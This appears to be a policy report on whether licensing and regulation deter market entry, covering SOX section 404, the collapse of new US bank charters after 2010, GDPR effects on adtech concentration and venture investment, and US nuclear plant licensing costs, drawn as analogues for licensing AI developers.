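Section 404 is supposed to prevent false accounts. GAO examined 100 corrections that companies had to make to their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Among companies exempt from the auditor's report, 73% blamed both ineffective controls and a serious weakness in them, compared with 59% of the others. Chance could easily produce that gap in such a small sample. The figures also cover why errors happened, not how often, so they are poor evidence that the auditor's report prevents errors.

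Error rates are more relevant, and the SEC's figures for 2014–2016 offer little support for the rule. On average, 2.5% of ordinary exempt companies had to make a material correction each year, against 2.7% of companies in the next size class, which had to hire an auditor. The rate was 4% among newly listed companies with a temporary exemption, but they were also younger. Auditors also miss problems. In a study of 53 companies that later corrected their accounts, only 34% had received a warning from their auditor during the period of the false accounts or the year before.

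Better accounts might also make capital cheaper, since investors accept a lower return when they trust the figures. A 2017 study compared 312 newly listed companies that qualified for lighter rules under the JOBS Act of 2012 with 757 earlier ones that would have qualified. The newer group sold their shares at a larger discount to the price the market then set, a sign of more expensive capital. But the JOBS Act relaxed several requirements at once, so the missing auditor's report may not explain the whole discount.

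In 2011, the SEC's staff reviewed companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million and advised against a wider exemption. They found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011). That conclusion puts the burden of proof on people who want to relax the rule, and someone who put it on the rule's defenders could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

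Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki surveyed the research on disclosure rules in 2016 and concluded, in a line quoted by Ewens and colleagues, that researchers are "still far from being able to perform quantitative cost-benefit analyses". Part of the difficulty is that the threshold method measures costs to individual companies much better than benefits that everybody shares. If section 404 makes investors trust the whole stock market more, companies just below the $75 million threshold benefit as much as those just above it, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal the gain. A similar study of an AI licence would have the same problem, because the licence's main benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would go to licensed and unlicensed firms alike.

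### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the main threshold to a $2 billion public float. Companies below it would not need the auditor's report, and newly listed companies would not need one for at least five years. According to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, about 81% of reporting companies would fall below the threshold, but they account for only about 6.5% of total public float.

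The SEC argues that its reporting rules contributed to the decline in public companies. The law professor George Georgiev supports a simpler system but opposes the SEC's proposed version. In his comment letter, he objects that Congress meant the lighter rules for new companies to be temporary, while the SEC would make them the permanent default for most of the market (Georgiev 2026). Accounting firms have a more direct interest, since they could lose more than $400 million in fees (Umesh 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*).

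In October 2026 the change was still a proposal, and Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework* gives the first half of 2027 as the earliest likely date for adoption. The SEC also wants to average float over ten trading days instead of measuring it on a single day, and to reclassify a company only after it has spent two consecutive years on the other side of the threshold. Both changes would make it harder for a company to get below the threshold by timing bad news.

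## Did regulation stop new banks from forming after 2010?

Companies can avoid section 404 by staying private, but an ordinary new bank needs a charter and deposit insurance before it can take insured deposits. Bank licensing is therefore a closer analogue to licensing AI developers. More than 100 new banks opened in a typical year before 2008, and almost none opened in the early 2010s. Senator Pat Toomey and many others blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis.

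### What founders need before they open

A bank's founders choose between a national charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and a charter from a state. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, must then agree to insure the bank's deposits. The OCC supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state banks that join its system, and the FDIC supervises the remaining state banks.

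FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016) describes how a new bank applies for deposit insurance. The founders submit a business plan, details of their managers and a plan for raising capital. A local examiner interviews them and judges the proposal against seven statutory factors, including the bank's earnings prospects, the character of its managers and the risk to the insurance fund. A regional case manager reviews the examiner's report and recommends approval or denial. Approved banks must meet conditions, such as holding a minimum level of capital for their first three years. According to National Law Review (2020), FDIC staff said their target was four to six months from a substantially complete application to approval.

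Application fees are tiny compared with the capital a new bank needs. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reproduces state figures from 2010 in which the median application fee was $3,000 and the median statutory minimum for capital was $1.5 million. In practice, new banks started with about $7.5 million in the median state, and New York's regulator indicated that a bank in New York City might need over $30 million.

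A new bank under FDIC supervision must keep capital of at least 8% of its assets. Unlike a fee, this capital still belongs to the shareholders, so the cost to them is a lower return. If a bank with $100 million of assets earns $800,000 a year, its shareholders make 10% on $8 million of capital. They would make 16% if they could run the same bank on $5 million.

### How many banks went missing

Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006 and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. Adams and Gramlich count 145 in 2006 and four in total from 2010 to 2015. No new bank opened in 2012, and only one opened in 2013, the Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which serves an Amish community in Pennsylvania.

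Entry then picked up slightly. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Number of new US banks continued to decline in 2024* (2025) lists nine new banks in 2021, 16 in 2022, eight in 2023 and six in 2024. American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?* reports four in 2025, and BauerFinancial's *De Novo Banks Gain Momentum* (2026) reports seven in the first half of 2026. The sources differ by a few banks for some years, but all the counts are far below the old level.

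The number of American banks fell by 14% between 2007 and 2013, with the largest decline among the smallest banks. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks failed or were sold at about the same rate as before, but new banks were no longer replacing them. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, simulated a more typical rate of entry. In the simulation, the number of banks fell by 269 instead of the actual 836, so the drop in new banks accounts for about 68% of the decline.

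The reason entry stopped is much less certain. Earlier research had linked entry to lighter restrictions, and in one survey the median community bank's compliance staff rose from one person to two in the three years after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis. The second employee is a fixed cost that would be minor for a large bank. But overhead costs relative to assets did not change significantly between 2007 and 2013 at banks with less than $1 billion in assets. That evidence is also weak, because banks do not report compliance costs separately and their accounts do not cover people who decided against founding a bank because of those costs.

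### Low interest rates or heavier rules?

Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used a statistical model to try to separate the causes. Low interest rates hurt a new bank more than an old one because the new bank has no older loans at higher rates and keeps much of its money in short-term deposits while it looks for borrowers. The average new bank in their data had $33 million of assets and kept 22% of them in federal funds, which earn the overnight rate between banks. That money earns about $360,000 a year at a rate of 5% and about $7,000 at 0.1%. Low rates also reduce the interest a bank pays its depositors, which makes up some of the difference, but deposits fund only about two thirds of a new bank.

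Their model covers about 3,100 counties in each year from 1976 to 2013. Each county gets a score for how profitable a new bank would be there:

score = local demand + interest rate + credit risk + regulation + chance

The data determine the weight on each term. A bank enters when the score is above zero, which is rare, since 97% of the observations have no new bank. The model represents regulation with a set of variables, each of which turns on when a major law passes and stays on. The last turns on in 2010, with Dodd-Frank.

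For 2006 the model gave 136 new banks, close to the actual 145. Adams and Gramlich then put in the economic conditions of 2013 but left the 2010 switch off, to estimate how many banks would have formed without any post-crisis change in regulation. The model gave 34, 75% fewer than its figure for 2006. They attribute that share of the decline to low rates, weak demand and other non-regulatory causes.

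The 75% drop attributed to the weak economy does not mean that regulation caused the other 25%. Keeping the healthy economy of 2006 and turning on the 2010 switch cut the number of new banks to nine, a drop of 94%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone could put off most founders. If the effects multiply, both together leave about two new banks. Of the 134 missing banks, counting the economy first attributes 102 to the economy and 32 to the switch, while counting the switch first attributes 127 to the switch and only seven to the economy.

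The switch also turns on everywhere at once, so it picks up the effect of regulation together with anything else that changed across the country around 2010, including a new fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich therefore say that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0 to 93% of the decline.

Their estimate for the economy is also less certain than it looks. They describe 75% as a minimum, but most of their alternative versions give between 61% and 86%, and the result depends on how they treat very low interest rates. Their main version uses the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% matters more than a fall from 5% to 1%. Before the crisis the rate had never gone below 1.1%, so the model is based on little evidence about rates that low. When they assumed instead that each percentage point matters equally, the economy's share fell to 52% in the data starting in 1999 and 31%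 in the data starting in 1976. They regard these figures as lower bounds.

McCord and colleagues objected that the model, taken literally, implies that even a full return to 2006 conditions would bring almost no new banks. They also noted that banks' net interest income was higher in this recovery than after the 1981–82 recession, when many more banks opened.

### The test after 2022

Adams and Gramlich could not test their model against a recovery in interest rates, but in 2016 the FDIC wrote that, if the model was accurate, more banks should open as rates returned to normal. The Federal Reserve raised its target to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023, and community banks' operating income rose markedly. Yet only eight new banks opened that year and six the next. Low rates may well have stopped entry in 2010, but they can't explain why so few banks opened in 2023.

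Jones and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, think technology is the main reason fewer new banks have formed. A bank that serves customers online doesn't need a branch in every town, so fewer places are left without a bank. Large banks can also spread the cost of software over more customers. In their model, which uses national figures from 1960 to 2023, private investment in information technology has the largest effect of any factor. Two measures of regulation also matter: the number of pages in the Federal Register (where federal agencies publish their rules) and the average opening capital of new banks.

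Under 2023 conditions, a substantial cut of one standard deviation in each measure would bring 13 more banks a year, although the paper's conclusion puts the gain at five or six. The higher figure fits the paper's separate estimates of four more banks from fewer pages and seven from less capital, because the two effects multiply. Either gain is a small fraction of 185.

This evidence for technology is only suggestive. The model has just 64 yearly observations, and spending on computers rose over the same decades as many other things that could discourage founders, perhaps including the cost of banking rules. The Federal Register also covers every industry, so its length is a crude measure of the rules banks must follow.

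### What happened when the FDIC changed its rules?

In August 2009 the FDIC extended its special supervision of new banks from three years to seven. During that time a bank had to meet an 8% capital requirement, be examined every 12 months and get the FDIC's approval before materially changing its business plan. The FDIC (2009) said that young banks were over-represented among the failures of 2008 and 2009, and that many of them had failed between their fourth and seventh years. The agency went back to three years in April 2016, after the number of problem banks had fallen from 884 to 203.

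The longer period applied only to banks that the FDIC supervised (Eberley and Pearce, *Rescission of Memorandum*, 2016). National banks, which the OCC supervises, are therefore a useful comparison group. The averages below come from the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), which lists applications for national charters by year. They leave out 2009 and 2016 because the policy changed partway through each year.

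| Period | FDIC's special supervision | National charter applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | 3 years | 49 |
| 2010–2015 | 7 years | 3 |
| 2017–2024 | 3 years | 5.5 |
| January 2025 to 5 August 2026 | 3 years | 25 |

If the longer supervision had been the main deterrent, founders should have switched to national charters, or at least kept applying for them. Instead, national applications fell from 57 in 2006 to 22 in 2009, and then to one in 2011 and none in 2012. Existing banks also opened far fewer branches in new markets, although the policy did not restrict them. The policy probably deterred some founders, but something that affected the whole industry caused most of the decline.

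The comparison cannot rule out regulation in general as a cause, since Dodd-Frank also applied to national banks and the FDIC had to insure them. The 2016 reversal is not a clean test either, because the Federal Reserve had begun raising rates a few months earlier. National applications, which the reversal did not directly affect, rose only to two in 2017 and five in 2018.

The OCC's figures also show that most of the deterrence happens before founders apply. Its approvals fell from 47 in 2006 to 13 in 2009, and by 2012 it had no applications to approve. The FDIC encourages founders to meet its staff before they file, so some may have dropped out without leaving a record. A regulator's rejection rate would therefore be a poor measure of how many firms a licence keeps out.

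### The applications of 2025 and 2026

American regulators received 31 charter applications in 2025 up to 19 December, nearly four times the total for 2024, according to Lawson and Mangulabnan (2025) of S&P Global Market Intelligence. Many came from technology and digital-asset companies. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, counts 14 applications for limited-purpose national trust banks, which generally look after assets for clients and don't take insured deposits. World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto venture, applied for a trust charter to hold digital assets and convert stablecoins (crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value), according to PCBB's newsletter for bankers (2026).

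The timing suggests that regulators' attitudes mattered more than interest rates. There were five national charter applications in 2023 and one in 2024, when rates were at or near their peak, and 18 in 2025, after the Federal Reserve had started cutting rates. By then the OCC was easing its application process. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, also credits the FDIC's new way of reviewing deposit insurance applications for the increase, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months*. But crypto companies had their own commercial reasons to want a federal charter, which may have little to do with interest rates or regulators' attitudes.

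New banks that do ordinary lending may need both friendlier regulators and higher interest rates. Few banks opened after 2016, when the FDIC had relaxed its policy but rates were still modest, or in 2023, when rates were high but regulators were wary. Seven banks, most of them community banks, opened in the first half of 2026. That pace would produce about 14 in a full year, roughly a tenth of the 2006 figure. Applications take time to turn into banks, so the full effect of regulators' friendlier attitude isn't visible yet.

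### What borrowers lost

Of the 1,042 banks that opened between 2000 and 2008, 634 were still operating in September 2015, and they held $214 billion of loans, according to the FDIC. That is a rough guide to how much the banks that never opened after 2010 might have lent. It overstates the loss to borrowers, because other banks would have made many of the same loans. Small businesses probably had the most to lose, since small banks have an advantage in lending to them.

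New banks are also riskier. The FDIC reports that 133 of the 1,042 new banks failed, or 12.8%, compared with 4.9% of established small banks. At the lower rate about 51 would have failed, so the $214 billion in loans came with about 82 extra failures. The Cato Institute argues that there is no evidence America has too few banks, and that consolidation has probably been good for consumers. Restrictions on branching had kept the number of banks unusually high, so some of the decline would have happened earlier without them.

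None of these works measures what borrowers paid or how much credit they went without after 2010. If other lenders did not replace a tenth of the $214 billion in lending, and each of those dollars would have been worth five cents a year more to the borrower than it cost to supply, the loss would be about $1 billion a year. If other banks made all the loans, borrowers would lose only through the higher interest that less competition allows, and most of that would be a transfer to the banks' shareholders.

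## Did Europe's data protection law concentrate markets and cut investment in start-ups?

Dodd-Frank applied to banks across the United States at once, so researchers had no unaffected group to compare them with. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers a better, though still imperfect, test. The European Union passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, while the United States had no general federal equivalent. Economists have closely studied how the GDPR changed competition, investment and entry in technology markets, which are closer to AI than accounting or banking. Unlike a licence, however, the GDPR lets a company start handling personal data without permission.

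### What the law requires

The law covers any information about a person, including an internet address or an identifier stored in a browser. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use such data. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) lists companies' main duties as auditing how they use personal data, collecting no more than they need, protecting it with measures such as encryption, and reporting a breach within 72 hours. People in the EU can see, correct, delete or transfer their data and object to its use.

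The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. National maximums previously ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022). The €20 million maximum applies to every company with less than €500 million of revenue, so a start-up with annual revenue of €5 million could in theory be fined four times that amount. In practice, most of the 1,279 fines made public by September 2022 were €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. Founders and investors didn't have that record when the law took effect in 2018.

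Obeying the law also has a fixed cost. In a 2020 survey by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000 on compliance.

### Difference-in-differences

Many studies of the GDPR use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group the rule covers with the change over the same period in a group it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that European start-ups close 100 investment deals a month before the law and 90 afterwards, while American start-ups go from 100 to 110. A before-and-after comparison for Europe gives a loss of 10 deals a month. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of 20, because it assumes that European deals would otherwise have risen to 110, as American deals did.

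The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. The method also assumes that the law didn't affect the comparison group. If ten deals had moved from Europe to America and nothing else had changed, the figures would be the same. The method would still estimate a loss of 20 deals, although Europe lost 10 and the world lost none.

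Researchers struggle to find a comparison group that the GDPR did not affect, because the law also covers foreign companies that target people in the EU, and some global companies applied its rules to all their customers. Several of the best-known studies therefore compare the same websites or apps before and after the law took effect in May 2018.

### Which suppliers did websites drop?

A typical website relies on other companies to sell its advertising space, count its visitors, host its videos and connect it to social networks. A visitor's browser contacts those companies, so outsiders can see which ones a site uses. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) opened the home pages of about 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made each visit appear to come from France.

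Just before enforcement began, the average site used 14.5 suppliers. A week later it used 12.4, a fall of 15%, and about three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. To measure how this changed market concentration, Johnson and his co-authors used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. They defined a supplier's market share as its share of all links between websites and suppliers.

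| Service | Index before | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17% rise took the index only from 146 to 171, which is still very low. The overall figure also combines services that don't compete with each other. The change in audience measurement is smaller in percentage terms but more worrying, since it added 239 points to a market that was already highly concentrated. American merger guidelines at the time treated a rise of about 100 points as a reason for scrutiny.

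By the end of 2018, the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, and the average site used as many suppliers as before. Only advertising stayed noticeably more concentrated. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same rise and reversal.

Part of the rebound was ordinary growth. Websites had increased their use of suppliers by 6% in the year before the deadline, and half a year at that rate would account for about a fifth of the rebound. Another likely reason is that regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the risk was small. When the industry revised its consent standard in autumn 2020, and again when the French regulator set an enforcement deadline in spring 2021, websites cut suppliers and concentration rose. These later episodes make it more likely that legal pressure caused the change in 2018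 and that the effect fades when enforcement weakens.

Peukert and his co-authors used a longer run of data, covering more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They found that sites cut their use of suppliers as soon as the law took effect, then went back to adding them at the old pace. Google lost proportionally less business than other suppliers, so its market share rose in advertising and audience measurement. Less popular websites made the deepest cuts. Sites outside the EU with visitors outside the EU also cut back, though the law didn't apply to them, so they would make a poor comparison group.

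### Why Google lost less than its rivals

A website has to make sure that its suppliers handle personal data lawfully, and users can sue the website over a supplier's violation. Checking a supplier probably costs about the same whether the supplier is large or small. If checking costs €2,000 a year, a website would keep an advertising partner that brings in €20,000 a year but drop one that brings in €1,500. Small suppliers would therefore lose more customers than large ones even if they obeyed the law just as well. The gap would widen if websites also believed that large suppliers were legally safer, or that a regulator would pursue Google before the websites that use it.

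The websites' choices fit this account. Of the sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handled personal data, compared with 6% among the others. Sites with a few European visitors cut more suppliers than sites whose visitors were mostly European. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked as much as the others but earned less from Europeans' data.

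It is less clear whether websites kept Google because it was legally safer. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large suppliers may have offered either better compliance or a better product, but they cannot tell from their data which it was. Websites kept Google and Facebook in 2018 even though both were more work to use, because neither had joined the industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent. The shift also favoured these two companies more than large suppliers in general. Among the other suppliers, the concentration index fell by 6%.

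Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites that used a consent tool and on sites that didn't, although some economists had expected consent forms to help big companies because visitors would agree more readily to names they knew. Few sites showed visitors a list of suppliers, so the businesses rather than their visitors chose the suppliers.

A licence could weaken or strengthen this preference for the biggest supplier. Customers who knew that a small developer had passed the same tests as a large one would have less to check for themselves. But if they remained liable for the developer's mistakes, they would still have a reason to choose the company with the largest legal team.

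This evidence does not establish how much society lost. Johnson and his co-authors measured how many websites used each supplier but not what the suppliers charged, so it is unclear whether websites paid more as a result.

### Venture capital

In a 2021 paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in European and American technology start-ups. Johnson reports that they found the number of European deals fell by 26% relative to the United States after enforcement began. The fall was largest for early-stage companies and those that relied on data or sold to consumers.

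In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined where investors came from, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. They found no sign that Europe and America were already diverging before the law passed. After May 2018, American investors led 20.6% fewer deals in European start-ups than the comparison with America implied, and the money in those deals fell by 13.2%. Deals led by European investors fell by 13.0% and their value by 4.5%. The results for European investors are borderline, since the paper describes them as statistically insignificant in its introduction but as significant at the weak 10% level in its results.

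American investors also became more likely to join European deals led by a local investor, who presumably understood the law better. American-led deals fell by about 25% for start-ups that worked with data and about 15% for the rest, as one would expect if the GDPR were the cause.

Some of the missing investment may have gone elsewhere. American investors acting without European partners made about 19% fewer deals in Europe relative to their deals at home, which were increasing. Any deals that moved from Europe to the United States would exaggerate this fall modestly, because they would also raise the count at home. On the paper's average figures, these investors made about four times as many deals at home as in Europe, so even if every missing deal had moved to the United States, the true fall in their European deals would be about 16%.

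Other deals may have been delayed rather than lost. Deals involving American investors fell by as much as 26% in the law's first ten months, but by the end of 2019 the gap had narrowed to about 15%. If investors had only been waiting for their lawyers to understand the law, the number of deals should eventually have risen above normal as they caught up. It hadn't by then, 19 months after the law took effect, but that is a short time in venture capital.

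Jia and his co-authors estimate that American investment in European start-ups fell by more than $1.58 billion a year. The investors could use that money for something else, so the loss to society is only the extra value the start-ups would have created. If they would have created 10% more value than the alternative, the loss would be $158 million a year.

Jia and Wagman acknowledge support from an organisation called Data Catalyst. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg took funding from the Marketing Science Institute, which has corporate members, and from a programme at George Mason University. Peukert and his co-authors reached the same conclusion about Google as Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, with funding from public research bodies in Portugal, Switzerland and Germany, so funding is unlikely to explain the concentration result. The two venture studies share most of their authors, so comparing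 them is a weaker check.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors compared the apps in Google's Play Store before and after the deadline and surveyed German developers. After the deadline, more apps left the store and fewer new ones arrived. According to Johnson, both changes were larger than those in a British study, where entry was 12% lower and exit 13% higher in the industries that the privacy regulator watched most closely than in other industries. Janssen and her co-authors then used a model of consumer demand to argue that the missing apps left consumers worse off.

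The apps that were never launched may matter more than those that were withdrawn. Developers usually know how many people use their apps, so many of the withdrawn apps were probably unpopular. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so fewer launches are likely to mean fewer successful apps. However, a before-and-after comparison of one store can't separate the GDPR's effects from those of anything else that changed there in 2018. A study that compared American app start-ups with American business software start-ups found only small increases in closures and small falls in venture deals.

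### Innovation and the value of privacy

Evidence on innovation is mixed. In a survey of German companies that Johnson cites, 35.0% said that data protection rules hampered their innovation and 4.7% said the opposite. However, another study found that patenting by IT service companies rose by 30%, though the estimate is imprecise. The number of companies selling privacy technology also grew almost eightfold between 2017 and 2023, to 368. Much of their revenue comes from other companies' spending on compliance, so their growth isn't clearly a gain.

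The benefits are even harder to value. In the second year of enforcement, European companies that used Microsoft's cloud service stored 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend. This was a gain in privacy for the people whose data the companies no longer held, though for the companies the law worked like a 20% tax on storage. Polish university students, surveyed before the law took effect, valued four of its rights at €6.50 a month in total. If 400 million Europeans valued them equally, the benefit would be about €31 billion a year, far more than the $7.8 billion that a privacy professionals' association expected the world's 500 largest companies to spend on compliance. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are a weak basis for such a sum, but leaving the benefit out would value it at nothing. Johnson concedes that economists have documented the law's side effects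 better than its intended results.

Pressure to lighten Europe's rules has grown. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, argued in a 2024 report that regulatory burdens on young technology companies help explain why Europe trails the United States in innovation. Relaxing the GDPR would give researchers another chance to test the law's effects, and Johnson noted in 2023 that Britain was considering changes to its version. A recovery in entry and investment would strengthen the case that the law had held them back. A weak recovery would be harder to interpret, because founders and investors who went elsewhere after 2018 may not come back.

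## Did licensing cause the cost escalation and the halt in US nuclear power?

A US utility needs a federal licence before it can build a nuclear plant, whereas the GDPR lets a company start work without prior approval. For decades, the utility always needed a second licence to operate the plant. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, reactors became several times more expensive and utilities stopped ordering them. Many supporters of nuclear power blame the licensing system. If they are right, it is the strongest example of licensing nearly closing an industry. Others think weak demand, high interest rates and poor management would have caused much of the cost increase and the fall in orders anyway.

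### Two permissions, then one

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Under both agencies, a utility first applied for a construction permit with a preliminary design, then submitted the final design and applied for an operating licence as the plant neared completion. Lawyers call this system Part 50, after its place in the federal regulations. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Sets Stage for Advanced Nuclear with New Part 53 Rule* (2024), 92 of the country's commercial reactors received their licences under it.

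A utility therefore spent almost all the money for a plant before it knew whether it could use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished plant has cost $4 billion and the utility pays 10% interest a year. A 5% chance of refusal is an expected loss of $200 million, and a six-month wait for the licence costs the same amount in interest. Long waits were far more common than refusals.

In 1989 the NRC added a combined licence, under rules known as Part 52, which covers construction and operation in a single decision. The agency can also approve a standard design or a site in advance, so that later applicants don't have to argue about it again. The first reactors to get a combined licence were Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia.

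### How reactors became unaffordable

In the mid-1960s, manufacturers sold some reactors on "turnkey" contracts, in which the utility paid a fixed price for a finished plant. Costs seemed to be falling, but they then rose for two decades. NRRI (1980), a research institute that served state utility regulators, calculated that nuclear plant costs had risen by nearly 18% a year over the previous decade. At that rate, costs grew to about five times their starting level, or about two and a half times after adjusting for consumer prices, which roughly doubled. Coal plants became more expensive too.

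Cost forecasts were also far too low. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which the average plant begun after 1970 cost 3.4 times its estimate. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island had reached five times its first estimate by 1980, and it never entered commercial service.

American reactors became more expensive as the industry gained experience. Eash-Gates and his co-authors examined 107 of them and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also found that the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four most common standard designs. Building times roughly doubled as well, from five or six years for typical reactors begun in the 1960s to more than ten for many that opened in the 1980s.

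Utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. After 1978 they placed no new orders for about three decades. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". The cover of its report showed a reactor in Washington State whose owners had suspended construction at 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion.

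A revival began in September 2007, when the NRC received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades. Over the following year it received 16 applications for 24 reactors, according to Lucas Davis, an economist at Berkeley. Natural gas prices were at a record high, Congress had approved new subsidies, and many people expected limits on carbon emissions. Gas prices then fell, and Congress did not pass the limits. The NRC licensed several plants that their owners never started building. Utilities began building only four large reactors, in two pairs. The owners of the VC Summer pair in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. By then, the estimate for the Vogtle pair had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, or from about $6,200 to $11,000 per kilowatt. The estimate kept rising until the second unit entered service in 2024.

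### Rules that changed during construction

The most direct charge against the regulators is that they changed the requirements while utilities were building. A new rule on separating electrical cables, for example, could force a builder to tear out finished work while crews waited for engineers to redraw the plans. Utilities found such changes hard to resist under the two-step licensing system, because they had started building from a preliminary design and still needed an operating licence.

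The nuclear advocate Jack Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, argues that manufacturers stopped offering fixed-price turnkey contracts because the Atomic Energy Act allowed the AEC to change the rules whenever it wanted. By 1968 it was clear that it would, so nobody could safely promise a price. Utilities accepted open-ended contracts because they could pass extra costs on to customers if the state regulator agreed. Regulated electricity prices are therefore partly to blame, since a utility facing competition would have had more reason to control its costs. Manufacturers had also lost a lot of money on the turnkey plants, which was reason enough to stop selling them.

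In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC issued many new requirements. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that the median overnight cost of these reactors, which excludes interest, was 2.8 times that of the plants finished before the accident, and that they took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke concludes that the extra cost reflects physical rework and redesign.

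The comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. The plants that opened after the accident had generally started later, when costs were already rising. A builder that pays engineers and supervisors for twice as long also has a higher overnight cost, whatever caused the delay.

Statistical studies from the period show more clearly that costs rose than why they rose. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff described the main ones in Multinational Monitor (1986). A team from Harvard and MIT found that nuclear costs had risen two to three times as fast as coal plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. William Mooz of the RAND Corporation then showed that real reactor costs rose just as sharply in the second half of the 1970s as in the first. Much of the increase therefore came before Three Mile Island.

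Mooz and Komanoff used regressions, which estimate how much each feature of a plant, such as its size or a cooling tower, adds to its cost. Stricter rules reached all the plants at about the same time, so a regression has to represent them with something like the date or the number of reactors already built. The estimated effect of regulation then includes anything else that raised costs in those years. The 2010 switch in Adams and Gramlich's banking model had the same weakness.

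Komanoff, a critic of the nuclear industry, largely agreed with it about why costs rose. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, he traced a sixfold rise in real costs over about fifteen years to more complex reactors, larger projects and closer regulatory surveillance. He blamed utilities, manufacturers and the government for failing to foresee the rise.

In *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990), Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, blamed the cost escalation on what he called regulatory turbulence. Using a federal database of construction costs, he found that labour for a typical nuclear plant in 1987 cost $1,520 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $520 for a coal plant. Field supervision alone cost $320 per kilowatt at a typical nuclear plant and $50 at a coal plant.

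Cohen's figures also include the nuclear plants with the best results, which needed only $660 of labour per kilowatt. Typical plants had the same regulator, so the rules in force cannot explain the twofold gap. Either some managers coped much better, or the rules changed at a worse time for some plants.

Opponents of a plant could use the licensing process too, because the public had a right to take part in hearings. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) linked pro-environmental attitudes and policies to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. The paper presents this as suggestive evidence, and the evidence doesn't show whether opponents worked through the licence or local politics.

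### What else went wrong in the 1970s?

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973, but by little more than 2% a year over the next ten years. Utilities that had planned for 7% growth had ordered far too much capacity, and reactors that were expensive and years from completion were natural candidates for cancellation.

*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that about 40% of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot be the whole explanation. But the figure is little evidence for or against regulation as a cause, because the rules had been getting stricter since the early 1970s.

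High interest rates made every delay more expensive. Suppose a builder spends *C* evenly over *T* years and pays compound interest at a rate *r* until the plant opens. The total cost is

*C* × (exp(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

The rate and the building time appear only as a product, so doubling either one has the same effect. With *C* at $1 billion, the formula gives:

| Building time | Interest at 6% | Interest at 12% |
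|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.20 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 12 years | $1.46 billion | $2.24 billion |

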